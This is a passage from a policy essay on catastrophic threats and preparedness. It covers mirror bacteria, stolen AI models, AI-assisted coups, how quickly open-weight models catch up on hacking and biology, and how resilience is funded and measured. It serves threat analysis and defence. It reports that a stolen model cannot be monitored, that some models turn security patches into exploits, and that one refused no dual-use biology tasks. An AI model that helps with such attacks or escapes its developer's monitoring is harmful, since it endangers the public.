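Some specialists think the danger from mirror bacteria is overstated. Perrin objected that there was too little discussion of what the immune system and existing drugs could do, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* makes the stronger claim that mirror bacteria would be easier to kill than ordinary ones. Complement, a part of the human immune system, constantly attacks any surface that lacks a protective marker. Ordinary bacteria survive by disabling complement with molecules of the right handedness, which mirror bacteria wouldn't have.

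Cooper and Sweere accept that parts of complement would still work, but doubt that the body would activate enough of its other defences. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* takes a middle position, describing mammals as "not completely defenseless" but reliance on the remaining responses as "likely not ideal". Only experiments with mirror molecules can narrow this disagreement safely. Even if the sceptics are right about people, a mirror bacterium could still destroy crops, which have no complement system.

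Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that the release of a mirror organism would be catastrophic at more than 10 per cent but not necessarily above 80. Even a 10 per cent chance is a strong reason not to make one, because chemists can produce useful mirror molecules without it.

#### What has to prevent it

Mirror bacteria could be a threat that is irreversible, too large for resilience alone, and hidden in its early stages. Researchers at Strathclyde and Durham have proposed, but not yet tested, the first method of detecting the bacteria, which uses fluorescent probes and measures how the light from a sample twists (Nield, 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*).

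Early warning may not help much either. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study from the research institute RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect few reliable signs that someone is close to creating it. They would treat countermeasures and resilience only as "constrained contingencies" and focus mainly on agreements not to create mirror life, above all with China. They also want the research to be open, because secrecy could make countries suspect each other of building a weapon.

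Adamala and colleagues recommend that funders refuse to support efforts to create mirror bacteria, that nobody produce certain complete sets of mirror components, and that governments consider monitoring purchases of some ingredients. They would not restrict most work on individual mirror molecules. They think engineering the bacteria to need an artificial nutrient would not make them safe enough, because somebody could later remove that safeguard.

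These limits depend on scientists' cooperation, and not all of them are convinced. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (2026) reports that one speaker at a symposium in Japan presented estimates of the economic benefits of mirror life.

### Could physical protection be enough?

Snyder-Beattie's team argues that people could survive even mirror bacteria with equipment that already exists. Walls block any microbe an attacker could design, and heat and disinfectant destroy it. Snyder-Beattie used to think survival might take something like spacesuits and airlocks, but the companion essay reports that, after more calculation, respirators and good air filtration "seem sufficient to protect an individual or household".

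The essay also considers whether people might survive infection but then starve or suffocate. It argues that industry could already make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions of people alive if every crop vanished overnight, a scenario it considers unrealistically bad. If all photosynthesis stopped, the oxygen in the air would last more than 1,000 years. The essay therefore attributes over 95 per cent of the existential risk from biology to pathogens that infect people directly, the kind that physical barriers can stop.

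This argument is persuasive for diseases that spread only between people. But if mirror bacteria lived in soil and dust, exposure would never end, and the requirements would be much harder to meet.

The Wells–Riley model shows how hard it would be to protect people from bacteria in outdoor air. Suppose the air contains enough bacteria for an unprotected person to inhale one infectious dose a day. Someone with a protection factor of 100 around the clock would inhale 3.65 doses in a year and have a 97 per cent risk of infection. A factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk to 31 per cent, and a factor of 10,000 to 4 per cent. Some military masks exceed 10,000. *The Four Pillars* acknowledges that a factor of 100 might not be enough outdoors, and suggests adding improvised fans to ordinary respirators.

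Sleeping without a mask would also be dangerous. Snyder-Beattie thinks disinfectant vapour would realistically reduce airborne pathogens about 30-fold in a building with normal air movement. Someone perfectly protected for 16 hours a day who slept the other eight in such a building would still inhale about four doses a year and face a 98 per cent risk. Bedrooms would need good filters as well as the vapour.

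Such rooms are possible. David Vetter, an American boy born without a working immune system, lived for 12 years in sterile enclosures. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for their people that can keep out biological agents, but together these would hold only about 0.2 per cent of humanity. Everyone else would need to seal their homes and filter the air within weeks. Power-station staff might have to live at work, and someone would still have to deliver food and water without bringing the bacteria indoors. *The Four Pillars* says that staying inside "is not a viable long-term strategy", so scientists would have to find a lasting medical solution while living this way.

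The protection people would need depends on the concentration of bacteria in the air, which nobody can measure because the organism doesn't exist. Snyder-Beattie expects traces nearly everywhere rather than dense clouds. If the air contained a thousandth of the amount assumed above, a protection factor of 100 would keep the yearly risk to about 0.4 per cent, and the plan would look quite practical.

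Even if the plan worked, the surviving society would have lost much of the natural world and perhaps most of its farming. That would be far better than extinction, but it would not make up for failing to prevent the release. Snyder-Beattie himself calls prevention "Plan A", and his team spent most of its 2025 budget on it. He thinks scientists' agreement not to build mirror bacteria has already cut the risk of a release by a factor of perhaps two to four.

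The best reason to prepare anyway is that limits on research may fail. The biologist Kevin Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that in all but a few plausible futures, humanity learns to build pathogens that could bring down today's civilisation. The treaty banning biological weapons offers little reassurance. The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme as it signed the treaty, and Scharfman and Strahle note that the treaty's support unit has four staff and no power to enforce it.

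### Stolen secrets

Theft of information is irreversible. A company can restore a file that an intruder has deleted, but backups and patches can't make a copied file secret again.

Some secrets cannot be replaced once they are stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. A bank can make leaked passwords worthless by issuing new ones within hours, but nobody can issue new fingerprints. An informant's identity and the design of a weapon cannot be replaced either.

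The most dangerous thefts would make other attacks possible. 80,000 Hours warns that a hostile state or terrorist group might steal an AI model or use a cyberattack to obtain information for a biological weapon. The developer could not monitor a stolen model, just as it cannot monitor an open-weight one, so the theft would also remove a source of early warning.

Resilience can still limit the harm after a theft. If the developer notices the theft, it serves as an early warning: the authorities know which capability was stolen, and they may have weeks or months to patch software or alert DNA suppliers before anyone uses it. But the main protection has to be restricting access by keeping fewer copies, letting fewer people reach them, and not recording information that nobody needs to keep.

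### AI-assisted seizure of power

The attackers in this case might be a head of government, a general or the leaders of an AI company, who use AI to take control of a country. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot. Like the small groups in earlier examples, the plotters would need fewer people if AI systems could do enough of the soldiers' and officials' work, so both refusals and warnings would become rarer.

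Resilience is a weak defence against a seizure of power because the institutions that would respond are the target. For example, the police can't arrest plotters who command them. A successful seizure could also be very hard to reverse, since the new rulers could use AI to watch for opposition and wouldn't need the public's cooperation the way past dictators did.

Institutions can resist if they act quickly. On the night of 3 December 2024, the president of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Enough members got inside to vote 190 to 0 against the declaration within about three hours, and he withdrew it before morning. Many of the soldiers had been reluctant to use force, and machines that obeyed orders might have kept the members out.

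The most useful preparations are therefore a kind of hardening, such as dividing control of the armed forces and giving courts and legislatures their own secure communications. Governments could also require military and police AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, though someone would have to check that nobody had secretly changed the systems. Above all, no small group should be able to direct the most capable AI systems without others knowing. Preventing this requires limiting access inside AI companies and governments as well as outside them, keeping records that independent auditors can inspect, and protecting employees who report abuses.

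More surveillance could worsen the threat of a coup, even though it is the obvious way to recover lost warning of terrorism. A system that monitors everyone to find terrorist plotters would also identify the people most likely to resist a coup.

### How the threats compare

The ratings below are judgements about the worst plausible version of each threat. The ratings for nuclear and conventional attacks are the best supported, while those for several pathogens and for seizures of power rely most on reasoning.

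| Threat | Tests it fails | What resilience still does | What must carry the load | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear detonation | Too fast; too large | Shelters people from fallout | Control of materials; deterrence of states | Physics and past use |
| Chemical or explosive attack | Too fast for those nearby | Treats survivors; keeps toxic stocks small | Intelligence; control of ingredients | Past attacks |
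| Silent pathogen | Hidden | Slows the spread with clean air; finds the pathogen by sequencing | DNA screening; restricted access to AI | Judgement, with HIV as a partial precedent |
| Several pathogens | Too large; response exhausted | Blocks airborne pathogens of any kind | DNA screening; restricted access to AI; fast police work after the first attack | Judgement |
| Mirror bacteria | Irreversible; too large; perhaps hidden | Might protect some people | Limits on research; control of key ingredients | Tests on mirror molecules; no organism exists |
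| Stolen secrets | Irreversible | Replaces passwords; prepares for later misuse | Restricted access; fewer copies | Past thefts; judgement about AI models |
| AI-assisted seizure of power | Response disabled; perhaps irreversible | Gives courts, parliaments and officials a chance to refuse | Restricted access to AI; independent oversight | Judgement |

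## Can the defences be built in time, and who will pay for them?

Many of the defences that could make up for lost warning do not exist yet, or exist only in small numbers. Someone would have to buy the respirators, refit the buildings and replace the old control systems, ideally before people who would misuse a dangerous AI capability can get it. The time available depends on how quickly such capabilities spread beyond the companies that first develop them.

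### Why restriction only buys time

Training the most advanced AI models costs more each year, but reaching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. Toner argues that this makes AI very different from nuclear weapons. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone who owned land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A government would face the same problem if it tried to keep a fixed AI capability, such as help with making a known virus, permanently out of the wrong hands.

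The price of a given level of AI capability can fall steeply within months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier and was about equally good at short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task at list prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. Hardware requirements fall too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best systems from a year or less earlier.

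Toner therefore treats the adaptation buffer as time to prepare. Governments and companies can lengthen it by delaying the wide release of a capability, or by forecasting the capability earlier so that preparation can start sooner. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

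### How long the buffer lasts

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a broad index of AI performance. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. These gaps grow by a day each day until a better open model appears, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights in November.

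Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates used different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean that open models had fallen further behind since July.

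*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. This is probably because developers tune their models to tests they can see. Defenders may therefore have a few months more than the shorter estimates suggest, at least for attacks that require unfamiliar work.

One buffer period for defenders has already ended. Five months after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, the company's report *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that GLM-5.3 could also build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. By late October, according to Epoch AI, researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update,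 for about $1,000 each.

The evidence on biology is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Its performance suggests that much of the buffer period Toner described in 2025 has passed, though it doesn't show that a novice could make a pathogen.

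All these measurements start from the day a closed model becomes public. Developers often have a capability privately before that, as Raschka notes, so defenders could gain time if companies told them sooner. But defenders could also have less time than the lag implies. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer.

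### What can be built in that time

| Task | Approximate time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fix a flaw that attackers are using | 43 days | Verizon's median for organisations |
| Bring the new US DNA screening rules fully into force | 340 days | The government's timetable |
| Build a vaccine factory | 2.5 years | Moderna's factory in Britain, from groundbreaking to opening |
| Get a large transformer | 1.5 to 4 years | Waiting times reported in 2024 |
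| Improve the air in 36,000 American schools | 7 years | Assumes 100 schools a week |
| Replace a country's industrial controllers | 20 years | Assumes owners replace 5 per cent a year |

Only the first of these fits within a lag of six or seven months, and many organisations miss even that target. (The school figure comes from the US Government Accountability Office's 2020 estimate of how many schools needed new or updated heating and ventilation.) At the assumed replacement rate, operators would replace less than 3 per cent of their controllers in six and a half months. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that Anthropic expects securing critical infrastructure to take years, while AI advances over months.

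Some useful work is quick. A company can disconnect equipment from the internet, make offline backups or rehearse manual operation within weeks. A government can order respirators that factories already make, although a large order might take many months to fill.

Slower projects depend mostly on forecasting for their lead time. If a grid operator has to wait four years for a transformer and the lag is six and a half months, it needs about three and a half years' notice of the capability. Nobody can forecast AI that precisely so far ahead. Slow projects therefore have to begin before anyone knows which capability will arrive, so the best candidates are measures that help against many threats, such as clean air and spare transformers.

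Finishing late is still much better than not finishing, because an attack wouldn't necessarily come as soon as the buffer ended. Righetti put the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group at about 1 per cent with AI help. If defences were ready four years after the buffer ended, there would be about a 4 per cent chance of such an epidemic in the meantime. That is a serious risk, but there would be about a 96 per cent chance that the defences were ready before the first such epidemic.

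### Restriction or resilience?

Writers differ on whether to put most of their effort into extending the buffer or preparing for its end. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to keep dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, and companies would guard the files that make up their best models and block dangerous uses.

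Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have an advantage. A cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Infrastructure operators may leave software unpatched for years or decades. A defender has to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs to find only one. They therefore conclude that governments should limit access to technologies that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

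In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach brittle. One advance that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if society had built no other defences. They think restriction can gain a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to license open-weight models and perhaps control ordinary access to commercial ones, which would burden people who had done no harm. American officials tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s in case it helped criminals. They later abandoned most of the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

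Toner supports limited delay, such as the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for some months, but opposes withholding a fixed capability indefinitely. She admits that fast progress could defeat her plan. If several new threats arrived within a few years, amid economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". *Beyond the Binary* proposes a similar middle course, in which developers release a model's weights only if they have credible evidence that they can control the risks, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

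Events in 2026 have made long-term restriction look less viable. Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview could not stop a Chinese company from releasing a comparable model. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets it as a sign that the agencies no longer think they can confine such capabilities to well-meaning users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models over the summer and decided against it.

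Restriction can also hurt defenders. Saxe complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could run a capable open model in secret while most defenders had no access to Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai made the related argument when it launched GLM-5.3 that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Critics replied that safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model.

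Hendrycks and colleagues still have a strong reply, because defences have been as slow as they feared. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo Ebola took 199 days to reach an efficacy trial, and perhaps half of the systems vulnerable to the PHP flaws will never get a patch. When defences are slow, extra time is valuable. Righetti's central estimate of 14,000 expected deaths a year implies that a six-month delay would prevent about 7,000 deaths on average, even if the capability spread in the end. (The uncertainty is huge, with a range from about 600 to more than 150,000.)

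They also answer the objection that China will not cooperate. The United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China to control weapons of mass destruction, because none of them wanted terrorists to have such weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect only to persuade the United States and China that no one should publish a model capable of helping to make these weapons, not to keep advanced AI from China. There is a small sign that Chinese developers accept some restraint. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing the model's weights so that selected security partners could test it. But a typical organisation takes three times that long to fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

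Kapoor and Narayanan's best reply is that an attacker with a dangerous model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Society can make these harder to acquire whichever model the attacker used. A respirator also protects its wearer just as well if the pathogen's designers used a stolen model.

These positions are closer in practice than they appear. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and they consider export controls on chips a modest measure. Both sides therefore accept a delay of several months. Recent restrictions in cybersecurity have gained about that much time, so their value depends mostly on how defenders use it. Longer restrictions are easier to justify for the few threats that resilience can't handle, such as mirror bacteria, where a late defence may be useless.

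### Why resilience attracts too little money

The people who pay for resilience often receive only a small part of the benefit. Suppose better ventilation would cost an office owner $100,000 and save $300,000 by preventing illness, but the owner's business would receive only $60,000 of those savings. The rest would go to employees' families, other firms and hospitals. Society would gain $200,000 overall, but the owner would lose $40,000. The same problem exists between countries, since wastewater monitoring in one country gives useful warning to all the others.

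Voters also don't notice successful prevention, such as an epidemic that ended after 20 cases. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although they estimated that $1 of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians who respond to voters will therefore spend too late. The US released about 85 million N95 respirators from its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic, and successive governments had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

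Many separate bodies also have to act. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is a main reason governments prefer restriction. A president can pressure a few AI companies by executive order, whereas resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, utilities, hospitals and schools. In June 2026, Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that political infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks.

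Defenders may have to spend more than attackers even with the same tools. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, warns that the most powerful AI may become too expensive to use on everything a defender must protect, while an attacker can concentrate on a few targets. For now, repairs are a bigger obstacle than the price of AI. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest takeover of a simulated company network used about $50 of computing. At that price, testing each of the roughly 150,000 American water and wastewater systems once would cost about $7.5 million. Repairing what the tests found would cost far more, because it needs engineers, new equipment and sometimes a shutdown.

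### Money in both directions

Toner's April 2025 essay suggested using the buffer for measures such as DNA screening, pathogen-agnostic medicines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. The United States has since taken one of these steps, publishing a DNA screening policy 19 months after the essay, but it has also cut several programmes that would help.

In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled awards to Moderna worth about $766 million, mainly for a bird flu vaccine. In August it began winding down 22 other messenger-RNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections and moved the money to other methods. Even if he is right about flu, the cuts weaken preparation for emergencies, because messenger RNA is one of the fastest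 ways to make a vaccine against a new virus. One of the two leading Bundibugyo vaccine candidates uses it.

Local defences have lost money too. In March 2025 the department tried to take back $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants, many of them to state and local health departments, though courts blocked part of the cut. CISA, which helps utilities and hospitals defend their computers, lost about a third of its staff that year.

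International funding is uneven. In March 2022, with COVID-19 still spreading, governments and foundations pledged more than $1.5 billion to CEPI, less than half of the $3.5 billion it wanted for its five-year plan. CEPI was short of money again during the 2026 Ebola epidemic. The World Bank and WHO estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics.

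AI companies have started to contribute. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". It did not say at the time how it would divide the money or how quickly it would spend it. OpenAI also led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a company that develops countermeasures to biological threats. Spending 4 per cent of the foundation's commitment on biological defence would provide $1 billion, about as much as *The Four Pillars* proposes for protective equipment, safer buildings and detection together.

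Relying on companies and philanthropists is risky because they can stop giving at any time, while stockpiles and monitoring need money every year. OpenAI's foundation also holds much of its wealth in OpenAI, so it would have less to spend if the company's value fell. A compulsory charge on AI developers would be steadier and would make those who profit from the risk help pay to reduce it. But one country can't easily charge a foreign developer that gives its model away. General taxation would suit measures such as clean air and backup power better, because they also protect people from natural epidemics and storms.

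### Does a promise of resilience weaken prevention?

If politicians and AI companies believe society can absorb attacks, they may do less to prevent them. Suppose better defences halve the harm from each successful attack, and developers respond by releasing more dangerous models, so that the number of attempts doubles. Expected harm is then unchanged, and society has also paid for the defences.

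Environmentalists used to have the same worry about adapting to climate change. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness". But the effect on public opinion may be small. In a survey experiment published in 2015, Amanda Carrico and colleagues found that Americans who read about adaptation did not become less willing to support cuts in emissions.

Companies have stronger incentives than survey respondents, because a developer that wants to release a profitable or prestigious model gains from the belief that society can cope with it. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could consider a country's resilience when deciding how strict a model's safeguards should be. They reason that a model with some hacking ability may deserve less concern in a country that can withstand cyberattacks. That makes sense if the assessment of resilience is accurate and the model stays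 in that country, but users of a model released in Australia can attack a hospital in Fiji. A developer should therefore judge an open-weight model by the resilience of the weakest places its users could attack.

Restriction can cause complacency too. A government that trusts AI companies to restrict access to a capability has less reason to spend on hospitals and backups. In both cases, the danger comes from treating a defence as finished before anyone has tested it. Governments can reduce this danger by paying for resilience first and relaxing other controls only after the new defences have performed well in realistic trials.

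### How would a country know it was ready?

Gandhi and colleagues designed their *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* to help answer this question, but their trial on Australia could not answer it. Some of their suggested indicators are indirect, such as the number of people on the programming site GitHub, used to estimate the supply of security specialists. Many of their sources for Australia were international rankings, which show only how a country compares with others.

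One such ranking has a discouraging record. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain came second. Both went on to have higher death rates from COVID-19 than many other rich countries. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had fewer deaths than usual in 2020.

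One explanation is that the index measured the capacity countries had, not whether leaders would use it or the public would cooperate. Researchers who compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates, but they found fewer infections where people trusted the government and one another. If the link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the Danish level might have prevented about 40 per cent of infections.

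But the raw comparison is biased against the index, because countries with good laboratories count more of their COVID-19 deaths and rich countries have more old people, who were at greater risk. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for both problems. They found that countries with higher scores generally had fewer excess deaths, with the United States an exception. The index may therefore be useful for predicting how countries fare on average, but it is of little use for predicting how any particular country will fare. That is a serious limitation for the Australian trial, which used a later edition of the index for its biological section.

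Exercises can reveal weaknesses that wouldn't appear in a list of assets. In a tabletop exercise, officials receive news of an imaginary crisis in stages and say what they would do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative ran one in 2025 about an AI-enabled biological attack. Such an exercise can show that two ministries each expect the other to take charge, or that nobody has the authority to share a sample across a border. But it can't show whether respirators would arrive, because participants only have to say they would send them.

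Governments also have to act on the results of their exercises. Between January and August 2019, American officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion and found shortages of protective equipment and confusion over which agency was in charge. Both problems returned a few months later with COVID-19. After Exercise Cygnus in 2016, British officials concluded that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, but by June 2020 the government had fully dealt with only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons.

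Practical trials would be a better measure. A government could put a harmless genetic marker into a sewer and time how long its monitoring network took to report it. It could ask 100 randomly chosen employers to give every essential worker a fitted respirator within 24 hours, or tell a water company to run a plant by hand for a weekend. Each trial produces a number that officials can compare with a target and with last year's result. If 70 of the 100 employers succeeded, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether a national plan is close to working. Trials can't reproduce the fear and confusion of a real attack, so a good result would overstate readiness somewhat.
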